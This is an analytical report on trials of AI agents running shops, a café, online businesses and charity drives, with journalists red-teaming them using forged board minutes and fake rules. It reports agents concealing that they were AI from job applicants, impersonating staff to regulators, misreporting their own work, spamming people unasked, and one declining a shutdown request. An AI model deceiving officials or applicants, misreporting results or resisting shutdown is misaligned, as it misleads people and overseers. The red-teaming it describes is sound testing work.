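Seymour's plan for checking the minutes was weak, however, because it relied on Long, the suspected forger, to produce the witness. The four possible witnesses were her colleagues, in a newsroom where people were working together to outsmart the machine. One was called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule, and another was called Joanna, presumably Stern. Seymour's list of actions did not include asking anyone at Andon Labs, which had set up the business and could have settled the matter in one message.

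Seymour then talked it over with Claudius, went into what Stern calls a tailspin, and accepted the board's decision. Everything in the machine was free again. The $80 limit didn't prevent this because it applied to purchases, not prices.

Stern does not report whether any of the four colleagues confirmed the meeting, or why Seymour changed its position, so it is unclear how an operator could prevent a repetition. If a colleague vouched for the minutes, Seymour followed its own procedure, and the operator would need to give it a more trustworthy person to ask. A better list of contacts would not have helped if Seymour dropped the procedure without getting confirmation. The second explanation would fit what Andon Labs had seen in Anthropic's offices, where Claudius often talked Seymour out of its initial strictness.

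### How much did the shop lose?

The newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. Stern uses the same figure for the whole period in the video *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*. But according to the article itself, Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of version one.

Other outlets' accounts of the losses also differ. The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000 within three weeks, while Wilkins puts Claudius about $1,000 in debt at the end of the trial rather than after the first week. According to AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* (2025), the agent spent more than twice its budget. All three retell the newspaper's story, so they are not independent evidence of the sum.

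"In the red" could mean two things. The balance may have fallen to minus $1,000, which would mean Claudius had used up its starting money and another $1,000, losing more than $2,000 in total. AdExchanger may have arrived at its figure this way. Or the shop may have lost a little over $1,000 altogether, leaving the balance just below zero. Either way, Stern could call the business bankrupt, at least by the rule in the office shop's system prompt, where Anthropic set the limit at a balance of zero.

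The smaller loss is more likely because the newsroom returned the PlayStation, which sold for roughly $500 in the United States at the time. A full refund would have reduced a loss of just over $1,000 to a little over $500, which matches the headline. A loss of $2,000 would still have been about $1,500, which few people would describe as hundreds of dollars.

That estimate covers only the first week. There is no separate figure for version two, in which the shop began charging again and then stopped. The estimate also leaves out Stern's unpaid work as attendant and the cost of running the models.

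### Disaster or successful test

Stern regarded the trial as a complete disaster, but Logan Graham, whose team at Anthropic designed Project Vend, saw every failure as something to fix. He called the journalists the most eloquent red teamers he had ever seen. He said that previous models would have done far worse, and that he expected Claudius or a similar model to make people a lot of money one day.

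The trial succeeded as red teaming. In three weeks the journalists defeated both setups, using at least one method, forged company documents, that Anthropic does not mention in its report on the second office phase. Testing an agent in a $1,000 shop can help a company find weaknesses before criminals exploit them in a real business.

Graham's claim about progress has less support. Version two resisted for a while but ended up making everything free, as version one had. The comparison between the two models also wasn't fair, because only version two had a supervisor, and the journalists attacking it had already had a week of practice.

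Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and rules because its context window filled up with instructions, conversations and old messages. This fits the first week quite well, since Claudius flatly refused the PlayStation when few people were writing to it and gave in after the channel opened. But the number of attackers rose along with the amount of text. With nearly 70 people trying different approaches, one was likely to find something that worked even on an agent with a perfect memory.

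The explanation fits the board papers less well. Claudius and Seymour had the relevant facts, had identified the probable fraud and had written down how to respond. They might still have lost track of this after more messages, but Stern does not report how much time or text came between the warning and the surrender.

Graham also pointed out that the model behind Claudius had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers customers. Anthropic had not added any special defences for the shop either. The trial therefore shows how a lightly protected agent behaves under heavy attack. Better protection might have stopped Barry's invented rule or Long's minutes, but neither version of the shop tested this.

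### Fortune tries Vendo

About six months later, journalists at the business magazine Fortune tried out Vendo, the Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for their conference in Scottsdale, Arizona. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) describes Andon Labs' technology as based on Claude but does not name the model. According to Lichtenberg, the staff immediately tried to break the agent.

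Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. Marijuana is legal in Arizona, and edible insects are unusual but not dangerous, so Vendo seems to have been more cautious than the law required. Lichtenberg does not give its reasons. Such caution does little harm when an agent is buying conference supplies, but a shopkeeper who turned down every odd request would lose business, as Claudius did with the Irn-Bru.

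One editor then used Claude to write the forged hotel letter, which named senior Fortune staff and included an instruction for Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. Petersson said he was relieved that getting illegal goods from an AI was not that easy.

A Fortune employee asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it declined. Petersson seemed less sure what to make of this refusal, and half-jokingly mentioned a self-preservation instinct. A simpler explanation is that the person asking was a customer. If an agent shuts down whenever a customer tells it to, any customer can put it out of business. Seymour's mistake in the newsroom was to give up its authority on the word of people who had no right to take it away. Vendo's refusal would be far more worrying if the request had come from Andon Labs, which is responsible for the agent,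 but Lichtenberg attributes the request only to a member of Fortune's staff.

Vendo had more trouble with its ordinary work. It lost orders and ended up rushing to buy everything the night before the conference. It also recorded purchases it had not made, which could have done more harm than the forgotten orders, because an agent that checks its notes will find the item marked as done and have no reason to look again.

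No one had to deceive Vendo to cause this. Lichtenberg does not report what the rush cost, how much Vendo could spend or whether a person approved its orders. The failure could have been expensive, for instance if Vendo paid extra for fast delivery, or it could have caused only some worry.

### Before and after?

In late 2025, two agents gave in to forged board papers. Some months later, a related agent rejected a forged letter. The trials differed in almost every respect that could affect the result, so the later rejection is not good evidence that the agents had learned to recognise fraud.

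| | Newsroom, version one | Newsroom, version two | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude, version not given |
| Task | Run a shop | Run a shop, with a supervising agent | Buy supplies for a conference |
| Testers | A handful, then nearly 70 | Nearly 70 | About 25 |
| Duration | One week | About two weeks | Not given |
| Purchases | Stern approved each one | Up to $80 without approval | Not given |
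| False authority | Invented compliance rule | Forged board papers | Forged hotel letter |
| Final response | Accepted | Accepted after initial suspicion | Rejected |

The difference in tasks alone makes a comparison difficult. The newspaper's journalists did much of their damage by getting Claudius to change its prices, whereas Lichtenberg describes Vendo as a buyer and mentions no prices for it to set. The people at Fortune also needed the supplies for their own event, so they may have been less eager to see the agent fail completely.

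The requests also differed. Developers train models to refuse help with weapons and drugs, and Claudius had already turned down a request for methamphetamine in Anthropic's office in 2025. A model has no comparable reason to refuse free snacks, which are harmless. Vendo's firm refusal of requests for firearms may still be an improvement on the Claudius that offered to buy stun guns for the newsroom. But that Claudius had refused such requests at first, and it made its offers in a trial where dozens of people kept pressing it.

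The most important difference between the two tests may be how persistent the journalists were. Claudius and Seymour also identified the forged minutes as probably fake at first, and gave in only after further discussion. Long's earlier success took more than 140 messages. Lichtenberg describes one letter and one rejection at Fortune. If the editor gave up after that, Vendo passed only the part of the test that Claudius and Seymour had also passed. A fair comparison would give both agents the same task and spending authority, and have someone as persistent as Long work on each for the same amount of time.

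## What happened when agents got a company card, a lease and staff?

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses on ordinary streets, a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna and a café in Stockholm run by one called Mona. By December it also had agents competing to build online businesses in a contest called Make Me a Million-Bench. Dozens of people in the newsroom had set out to get free goods from Claudius, but few people tried to cheat the later agents, so their results are a better guide to how an agent handles money in ordinary trade.

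None of these businesses was making a profit at the latest count. The agents wasted money on stock and deliveries, but the bigger problem was that too few people bought anything.

### Who did what at Andon Market

Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna managed the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the corporate card. The post in Luna's voice on Andon Market's website also mentions a bank account. According to SFist, customers completed a purchase by calling Luna from an iPad in the shop.

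Luna used these tools to find painters on the review site Yelp, give them instructions by phone, pay them and leave a review, according to the Ukrainian site bzh.life, which summarises Bloomberg's report. It also applied for a loan. A loan in the company's name would have given Luna money beyond its $100,000 budget, and Andon Labs would have had to repay it.

The table shows how Luna and the company's staff divided the work.

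| Matter | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned the interior and hired painters | Signed the three-year lease |
| Permits | Sometimes struggled with them | Helped to obtain them |
| Stock and prices | Chose the products and set the prices | Provided the $100,000 budget and the company card |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose the staff | Formally employ and pay the staff |
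| Shifts | Drew up the schedule | Arrange the pay when Luna cancels a shift |
| Dismissal | Recommended it when asked | Raised the matter, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

The lease affects the accounts most. At $7,500 a month, the rent comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget. People had taken on this fixed cost before Luna began, and Luna could do little about it except sell more.

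### Candles and an empty shop

Luna failed to schedule anyone for the shop's opening weekend, then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute, SFist reports. According to bzh.life's summary, Luna had too few people for a busy weekend and changed the schedule after discussing it with the team. In both accounts, the mistake did little harm because someone was willing to work at short notice.

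The candles became better known. Bloomberg put them in its headline, and the New York Times, quoted in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, found candles in all shapes, sizes and smells. It also found empty front windows, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and four copies of a book about mushrooms. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) concludes that AI can do retail tasks quickly but struggles with judgment and context.

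Overordering candles was a small expense compared with the rent, which comes to about $250 a day. Surplus candles worth $1,000 would equal four days' rent, and the shop might still sell some of them. The odd selection as a whole may have done more damage. The empty window and lack of a sign also gave people who hadn't read about the shop in a newspaper little reason to come in.

Luna also did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, sometimes by choice. The Observer reports that Luna told a member of Andon Labs' staff that leading with this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant pointed out that Luna's camera was off and he couldn't see a face, it replied that it was an AI and had no face. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told Moneywise that he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment. Luna had a business reason not to disclose that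 it was an AI, but applicants have a strong interest in knowing this before they take a job.

### Half the sales it needed

Early reports put the shop's first loss at about $13,000, a figure bzh.life attributes to Bloomberg. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives that sum as the amount Luna had spent. If Sources is right, the loss was smaller, because customers' payments covered part of the spending.

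The Observer's figures, from spring 2026, are more useful. Luna estimated that the shop cost roughly $14,300 a month to run and brought in $6,000 to $8,000. That revenue barely covered the rent, and the shop was losing $6,300 to $8,300 a month. At that rate, the full $100,000 would last 12 to 16 months of the 36-month lease, even if Luna had spent nothing on setting up the shop.

The real shortfall was probably larger, because Luna's estimate seems to omit some costs. Two full-time employees at about $19 an hour, roughly San Francisco's minimum wage, cost nearly $6,600 a month. After wages and rent, about $200 of the monthly estimate is left for stock, electricity and running the model. Either the staff worked less than full time or the estimate omits much of the spending on goods. Luna also estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, which comes to almost the same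 monthly total and has the same weakness.

Luna had also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In mid-August, more than four months after the opening, Stan reported that the store had made sales but no profit.

It is harder to say how much of this was Luna's fault. A human manager with the same rent, two employees and no established customers might also have lost money in the first months, and Andon Labs did not run a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. But Luna had free publicity from newspapers and television stations, which most new shops lack. One of its employees said in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) that he was more concerned about Luna's failure to make money than about his colleague's dismissal.

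### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy in an employee handbook months earlier, but no longer took it into account. The company says the handbook had disappeared from the agent's memory.

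For months, Luna responded to the problem with warnings and extra training, Stan reports. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a conversation would be the best way to dismiss the employee.

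Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the people behind the project seem to have led Luna to this decision. The order of events supports him. Luna's operator asked it to think again after it proposed a warning, which gave it good reason to infer that the operator wanted a different answer. The episode shows that Luna can apply a rule when reminded of it, but it is weak evidence of whom Luna would dismiss on its own. Andon Labs concedes much of this, calling the episode "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act" in a description quoted by the commentator Goryachev.

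The employee also came closer than anyone else at the shop to misusing the agent's money. They asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew permission. The employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended. Luna could not enforce such orders from a chat window, and a person with physical access to the card could spend money without its approval.

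Luna then rushed to replace the employee, who was always late. It recommended someone who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview, a sign that the replacement might also be unreliable.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the case as *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), and the entry's AI-generated summary attributes significant financial losses to Luna's limited memory and poor decisions. The lateness can explain only a small part of those losses. If each of the 17 late shifts had cost the shop half a day's sales, it would have lost about $2,000 in revenue over several months, but it was falling short by at least three times that every month.

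Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. He also warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people might not want to work for such managers. That may become a problem, but in this case Luna was too lenient.

### What protects the staff

Andon Labs guarantees the pay and legal protections of Andon Market's employees, so they don't depend on Luna for their wages. The company says that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though its launch announcement added "for now", according to Fortune.

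These protections limit the harm the agent can do, but they don't make it a good manager. In April, SFist ran a headline accusing Luna of paying female employees less, although Andon Labs promises fair wages. As the legal employer, Andon Labs would be responsible for any such difference, whoever proposed the salaries.

Mona's employees in Stockholm dealt with late-night messages and mistakes over their leave, according to an AFP report on the Greek site Newsbeast. But in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak called Mona a surprisingly good boss. He found it communicative, could add his own items to the menu, and preferred the job to his previous ones in cafés.

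Employees in San Francisco disagree about Luna, their AI manager. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because Luna was "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others found working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Both reactions would worry an employer trying to make a profit.

### Mona's café

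The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Mona, the agent running the café, used Google's Gemini instead of Claude. Andon Labs signed the lease and told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself, and ask for new tools if it needed them.

Mona was good at getting the café open. It read the lease and listed tasks by urgency, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers, wrote the menu and hired two baristas. Grzelczak at first thought the job advert was a joke because it appeared on 1 April.

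It could also sell. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. If that total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

Mona's purchasing went much worse. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. According to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison, the baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

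Poor timing made things worse. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In the first two weeks it missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One of these arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

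Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames Mona's limited context window for the excess stock (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). This would also explain the duplicate orders, and Luna's lost handbook looks like the same kind of failure. Requiring Mona to check a reliable record of stock and deliveries before ordering should prevent much of this.

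A better memory alone would not have prevented the mistakes with the eggs and tomatoes. Mona had noticed a real problem with the tomatoes but chose a remedy suited to soup, although nobody had misled it about the sandwiches. It knew enough about food to write a menu but didn't think through what a barista would do with the delivery.

### From busy to nearly empty

Observers read the café's early figures very differently. PYMNTS wrote that business had boomed, while Landymore's headline said Gemini was driving the café out of business. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, which carries an Associated Press report, gives the figures behind the gloomier view. The café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000.

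One-time setup costs probably explain the missing $16,000 or so better than the needless supplies Landymore blames, since gloves and napkins are cheap. The Associated Press reports that Mona spent much of the money on setup. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the same budget, it would account for most of the sum on its own.

The café's early popularity is also hard to judge. AFP reported 50 to 80 customers a day in the first week, and Backlund told the Observer that sales that week came to 10,000 kronor. If the café was open every day, that is less than 30 kronor per customer, barely enough for a coffee in Stockholm. Many visitors must have come to look at the screen showing the café's transactions or to talk to Mona on the customer telephone.

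By autumn the curiosity had worn off. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's token costs, the fees for the text the model reads and writes, equalled or exceeded the café's revenue, even before rent, wages and coffee were counted.

A new business can spread its setup costs over several years, but a café whose manager costs as much as it takes in can't recover unless sales rise or the manager becomes much cheaper. Anthropic did not mention computing costs when it described the profits in its office shops, and in Stockholm those costs were large enough to cancel out a day's sales. In April, the post in the voice of Luna, the San Francisco agent, had warned that novelty brings people in only once, which also fits the Stockholm café.

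### What Mona told the authorities

Mona obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating. For the seating permit, it sent the Swedish police an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of Willison's post. Mona could have asked a barista for a photograph instead.

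Mona also posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for a licence to serve alcohol, because it believed that officials would give a human priority over an AI, the Observer reports. According to PYMNTS, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Nobody had asked it to deceive the authorities. As with Luna's job interviews, the agent had worked out that hiding that it was an AI would help the business.

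A spending limit does not prevent this kind of behaviour. The officials lost time, and the employees might have had to explain statements they had never made. Neither group had chosen to take part, unlike the customers who came to see an AI-run café.

Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Andon Labs is the most obvious answer, since it signed the lease and set up the business. But the baristas would also be in a difficult position if they had followed a bad instruction from Mona. An investigator would have to reconstruct the decision from Mona's messages.

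### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

A shop and a café depend on their location, rent and staff. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), removes most of these factors. The agents think up their own businesses, run them on the internet and compete to make the most profit from real customers.

On 5 December 2026, all fifteen businesses were losing money. Together they had made twelve sales and lost $2,742, and ten of them had sold nothing. Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk had made the most sales, four each, but had still lost $177 and $134. Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and had the largest loss, $503. Exhibit Volume had sold nothing but had lost only $18.

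Andon Labs lists the businesses in three groups of five. The company logos beside eight of them suggest that the groups correspond to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Probable maker of the models | Sales | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | $1,013 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $447 |
| Google | 1 | $1,282 |

All fifteen agents lost money. Anthropic's models found nearly all the customers, but OpenAI's lost the least. Andon Labs chose profit as its measure, so an agent that spends almost nothing and sells nothing scores higher than one that spends more to find customers than it earns from them.

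The totals are weak evidence for ranking the models. One good week could change the order, and some names suggest Christmas businesses whose busiest weeks were still ahead. A fair comparison would also have to account for each agent's spending limit, time in business and help from people, none of which can be seen from sales and losses.

The results are more informative about demand. Most of the businesses had no shop window, local newspaper or curious passers-by to bring them customers, and they sold almost nothing. They lost money without anyone having to trick the agents. An agent can now easily build a website and think of a product, but it still has to find strangers willing to pay for the product.

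Andon Labs had reached a similar view of its agents before any of these businesses opened. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes them as using tools effectively and handling smaller tasks well but struggling with long-term planning and general judgment. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention by the staff. The agents also tended to put pleasing customers before profit. The later businesses had far fewer customers to please, but their agents still struggled with planning.

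### Experiment or advertisement?

Andon Labs says it runs these businesses to find out what agents can do before other companies rely on them. Its founders say they have no plans for a chain of AI-run shops, and SFist reports they never expected Andon Market to make much money. They want to watch the agents closely, measure how much independence an AI can responsibly have and use the results to improve their benchmarks. Backlund told Moneywise he also wants people to form an opinion on whether they want AI managers at all.

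Barmann writes that Andon Market has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for the startup, and admits that writing about it helps the marketing. But he also thinks the stunt may foreshadow what happens at ordinary businesses.

The company has a commercial interest. Y Combinator, an investor in young startups, backs it, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Its co-founder Petersson argues in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that AI may soon change society so drastically that it is worth acting as if it will. A company that tests agents benefits when people believe this, because they will then want to know whether the agents are safe.

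Publicity and research can go together, and Andon Labs has been unusually willing to publish its agents' mistakes, including the eggs, the impersonated employees and the forgotten handbook. But funny failures are good advertising for a company that sells tests, so its openness about them doesn't show how far the experiments are research and how far they are publicity. Monthly accounts that included wages, computing and staff time would attract less attention but be more useful to anyone thinking of hiring an agent.

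The company's commercial interest is more likely to affect how it describes the agents' independence. Backlund told the Observer that focusing on the failures hides how capable the agents are, and that the company wants to show their ability. Fortune reports that Petersson speaks of businesses with no human "decision-makers". Yet people at Andon Labs chose to take on the lease in San Francisco, intervened over the employee's lateness and had the final say on the dismissal.

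## How did the AI Village agents raise money for charity?

The AI Village agents asked strangers for donations, so they had even less to offer than Andon Labs' agents, which could set up a business but found few customers. They raised $1,984 in spring 2025, and newer, more capable models raised $510 when they tried again a year later.

The agents did not hold the donations, so nobody could persuade them to give the money away. People could still waste the agents' time, and the agents took up a lot of other people's time unnecessarily. Later restrictions reduced this nuisance but also cut the agents off from the people most likely to donate.

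### Computers, a chat room and an audience

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, came up with the idea for the village. According to Tekofsky, he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming everything they did. AI Digest started with four agents.

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access and a Google account that includes email. The model receives screenshots and replies with actions, such as clicking a point on the screen or writing to the group chat.

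Screenshots and messages fill up the context window, so after every 40 actions the scaffolding prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember and then starts a new session with those notes. Binksmith, who co-created the village, admits that agents sometimes leave out something important. For example, an agent that doesn't mention its X account in its notes may never post there again.

Anyone could watch online, and from April to August 2025 viewers could also write to the agents in the chat. Binksmith says the first agents were so bad at using computers that they needed people's help to make progress.

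### From donor to charity

The agents collected donations through JustGiving in 2025 and mainly through Every.org in 2026. Both websites let users create a fundraising page for a charity. The agent writes the appeal and sets a target, and the donor pays through the platform, which passes the money to the charity.

Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026) that the agents never handled the money. The agents got other facts about the campaign wrong, so their word is weak evidence, and the platforms' own pages are better. JustGiving's notice on *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* treats the charity as the recipient of the donations. Every.org lists the 2026 appeal among the fundraisers on its page for the medical charity MSF, *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)*, along with the charity's American tax number. Nothing suggests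 that the agents could withdraw money from either platform.

One possible exception came on the last day of the 2025 drive, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed a viewer who had offered one SOL, a unit of the cryptocurrency Solana, for the malaria campaign. Someone might have had to hold or sell the coin before the charity could benefit. AI Digest does not report whether the viewer sent it.

Although Claude did not hold the donations, it told donors on the malaria page that 100% of their donation would go directly to the charity's life-saving work. JustGiving states on the same page that charities pay it a small fee. It also warns that the charity had neither consented to the appeal nor reviewed it, and that the charity could use the donations for any purpose, regardless of any promises on the page.

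### Four agents and their visitors

The first drive ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025. The agents compared charities using estimates from GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do with each dollar, and quickly chose Helen Keller International. The charity gives children vitamin A supplements, and the agents cited a cost of $3,500 per life saved. They later added Malaria Consortium for donors in the European Union who could not give to Helen Keller International. Each appeal had a target of $3,500.

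Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work and was the only agent to take part from beginning to end. It set up the first donation page, ran an account on X, sent a press release and held a question-and-answer session. Its most popular posts were a parody in which mosquito executives panicked about donations to malaria prevention.

The others contributed much less:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a donation page at the same time as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and failed.
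- OpenAI's o1 took charge of Reddit, where it tried to build up a reputation by commenting before it posted an appeal. Reddit suspended it for being a bot.
- GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the staff could not work out.
- Its replacement, GPT-4.1, wrote false reports about what other agents were doing, and the staff eventually asked it to go back to sleep.
- OpenAI's o3, which replaced o1, made images for the campaign.
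- Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found a way to share one of these images after the usual method had failed.

Several of the agents filled in simple forms incorrectly. They typed an email's subject into the recipient field and its message into the subject line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors by email, because thanking people encourages them to give again. It wrote the whole email and then made up an address, and a person had to explain that troubleshooting would not get the message delivered.

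Sharing files was just as hard. An agent would set a Google document so that anyone with the link could open it, but its teammates would still get an error message. On the last day only o3 could open its own spreadsheet, so it copied the updates into the chat. Many of these documents were of little use. The agents wrote so many plans, trackers and reports that the staff had to urge them to do something else. On day 35 the agents, which had believed they were all sharing one computer, discovered that each had its own.

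Viewers added to the confusion by getting the agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos, program an arcade game and write maths exercises in Spanish for someone's daughter. One agent began to explore a connection between effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and the video game company EA Sports. Other agents tried to set up a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. AI Digest had to moderate the chat earlier than planned.

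Requests like these had cost Anthropic's office shop money, but in the AI Village they only took time. They came from people watching the agents, a group Tekofsky identifies as the main source of donations in 2025.

### Is $8.27 an hour a good result?

Four agents working two hours a day for 30 days makes 240 agent-hours. Dividing the $1,984 by that gives $8.27 an hour.

The 30-day figure comes from Tekofsky, but AI Digest says the drive lasted 38 days. The longer figure probably includes weekends, when the village did not run. The period from 2 April to 9 May has 38 calendar days, 28 of them weekdays. With 28 working days, the result rises to $8.86 an hour. If the agents had worked all 38 days, it would fall to $6.53.

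The average also doesn't show how unequal the agents were. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is credited with all the donations, it raised about $33 for each of its hours, and the other agents raised nothing. But its audience did part of the work, by helping it with forms and donating. The figure also leaves out the cost of the models and staff, so it isn't comparable to a fundraiser's wage.

The amounts are reasonably certain. *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows $1,481.00. The malaria fundraiser's page shows $502.26, while the project reports $503.

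### Squirrels, T-shirts and 44 orders

The agents came closer to running a business in June and July 2025, when Binksmith told four of them to open competing merchandise shops. They needed no money for stock because they used Printful, which makes a product only after a customer orders it, and they had no advertising budget. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agents received Binksmith's details for the steps that required a human's identity.

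Viewers soon began giving the agents false market research. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that they claimed squirrel merchandise was up 225% and a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini switched to squirrels and then to bears. Claude Opus 4 itself invented a 38.5% discount that customers were supposedly getting at its checkout. OpenAI's o3 went through the checkout, found no discount and published an article about it.

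Binksmith checked the Printful accounts at the end and gave the agents these results, according to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |
| Total | 44 | $979 | $255 |

Without that check, the results would have looked very different, because Opus had counted 40 orders and o3 none. In AI Digest's own account of the contest, a model wrote that Gemini never managed to list a product, although Gemini had sold four. The profits don't include the cost of running the models.

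Some customers regretted their purchase. Most of the T-shirts came in only one size because the agents had not realized they had to select each size separately, and one viewer bought an extra-small shirt that did not fit. Even so, the four agents took 44 orders in three weeks. Andon Labs' fifteen online businesses had made only twelve sales in total at the latest count, which suggests that the village's sales owed more to its viewers than to the agents' skill at running a shop.

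### Kindness nobody had asked for

Binksmith closed the chat to viewers after August 2025 because newer models could work without help and he wanted to see what they did alone. The agents still had email and began contacting people who had never heard of the village.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines about 300 emails that Claude models tried to send to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained false claims. For instance, the charity Heifer International had declined to use a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualified for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the polite refusal as proof that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that the tool had been "validated". Opus 4.1 had received its own refusal and noted it correctly, but still wrote to other organisations that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

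Only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. By Christmas they had become better at finding real ones. Binksmith had asked them to perform random acts of kindness and count only those that recipients confirmed they appreciated. The agents instead sent thank-you emails and checked that each one had gone out. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that they had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, with one confirmed positive response.

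One recipient was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the village's logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address. It added ".patch" to the web address of a code change Pike had made on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Doing this reveals the author's email address. Pike responded with a furious public post.

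The next day, 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and he soon extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. He told Willison's readers that he was persuaded by Pike's strong reaction and the unexpectedly negative response from others. He conceded that he should probably have acted earlier, when the agents were emailing charities.

Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents directly. AI Digest's account, also written by a model, places their complaints before the ban, but this order is doubtful. The account puts van Rossum's complaint earlier than Opus's first message to him, going by the times in Willison's logs. An agent's message about the complaints also refers to a new policy that was already in place. Pike's post is therefore more likely to have prompted the ban.

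### Asking permission to write to people

The approval tool was added in April 2026, during the second charity drive. Before an agent contacts a person or posts on a website meant for people, it has to submit the recipient and the text to the staff, who approve the message only if they think it would provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents may reply to people who wrote to them first, and they need no permission to contact other AIs.

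Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated the value of their messages to people or didn't consider it at all. He doesn't mention the December complaints, but the connection is fairly clear because the complaints led to a ban and the tool let agents request exceptions to it.

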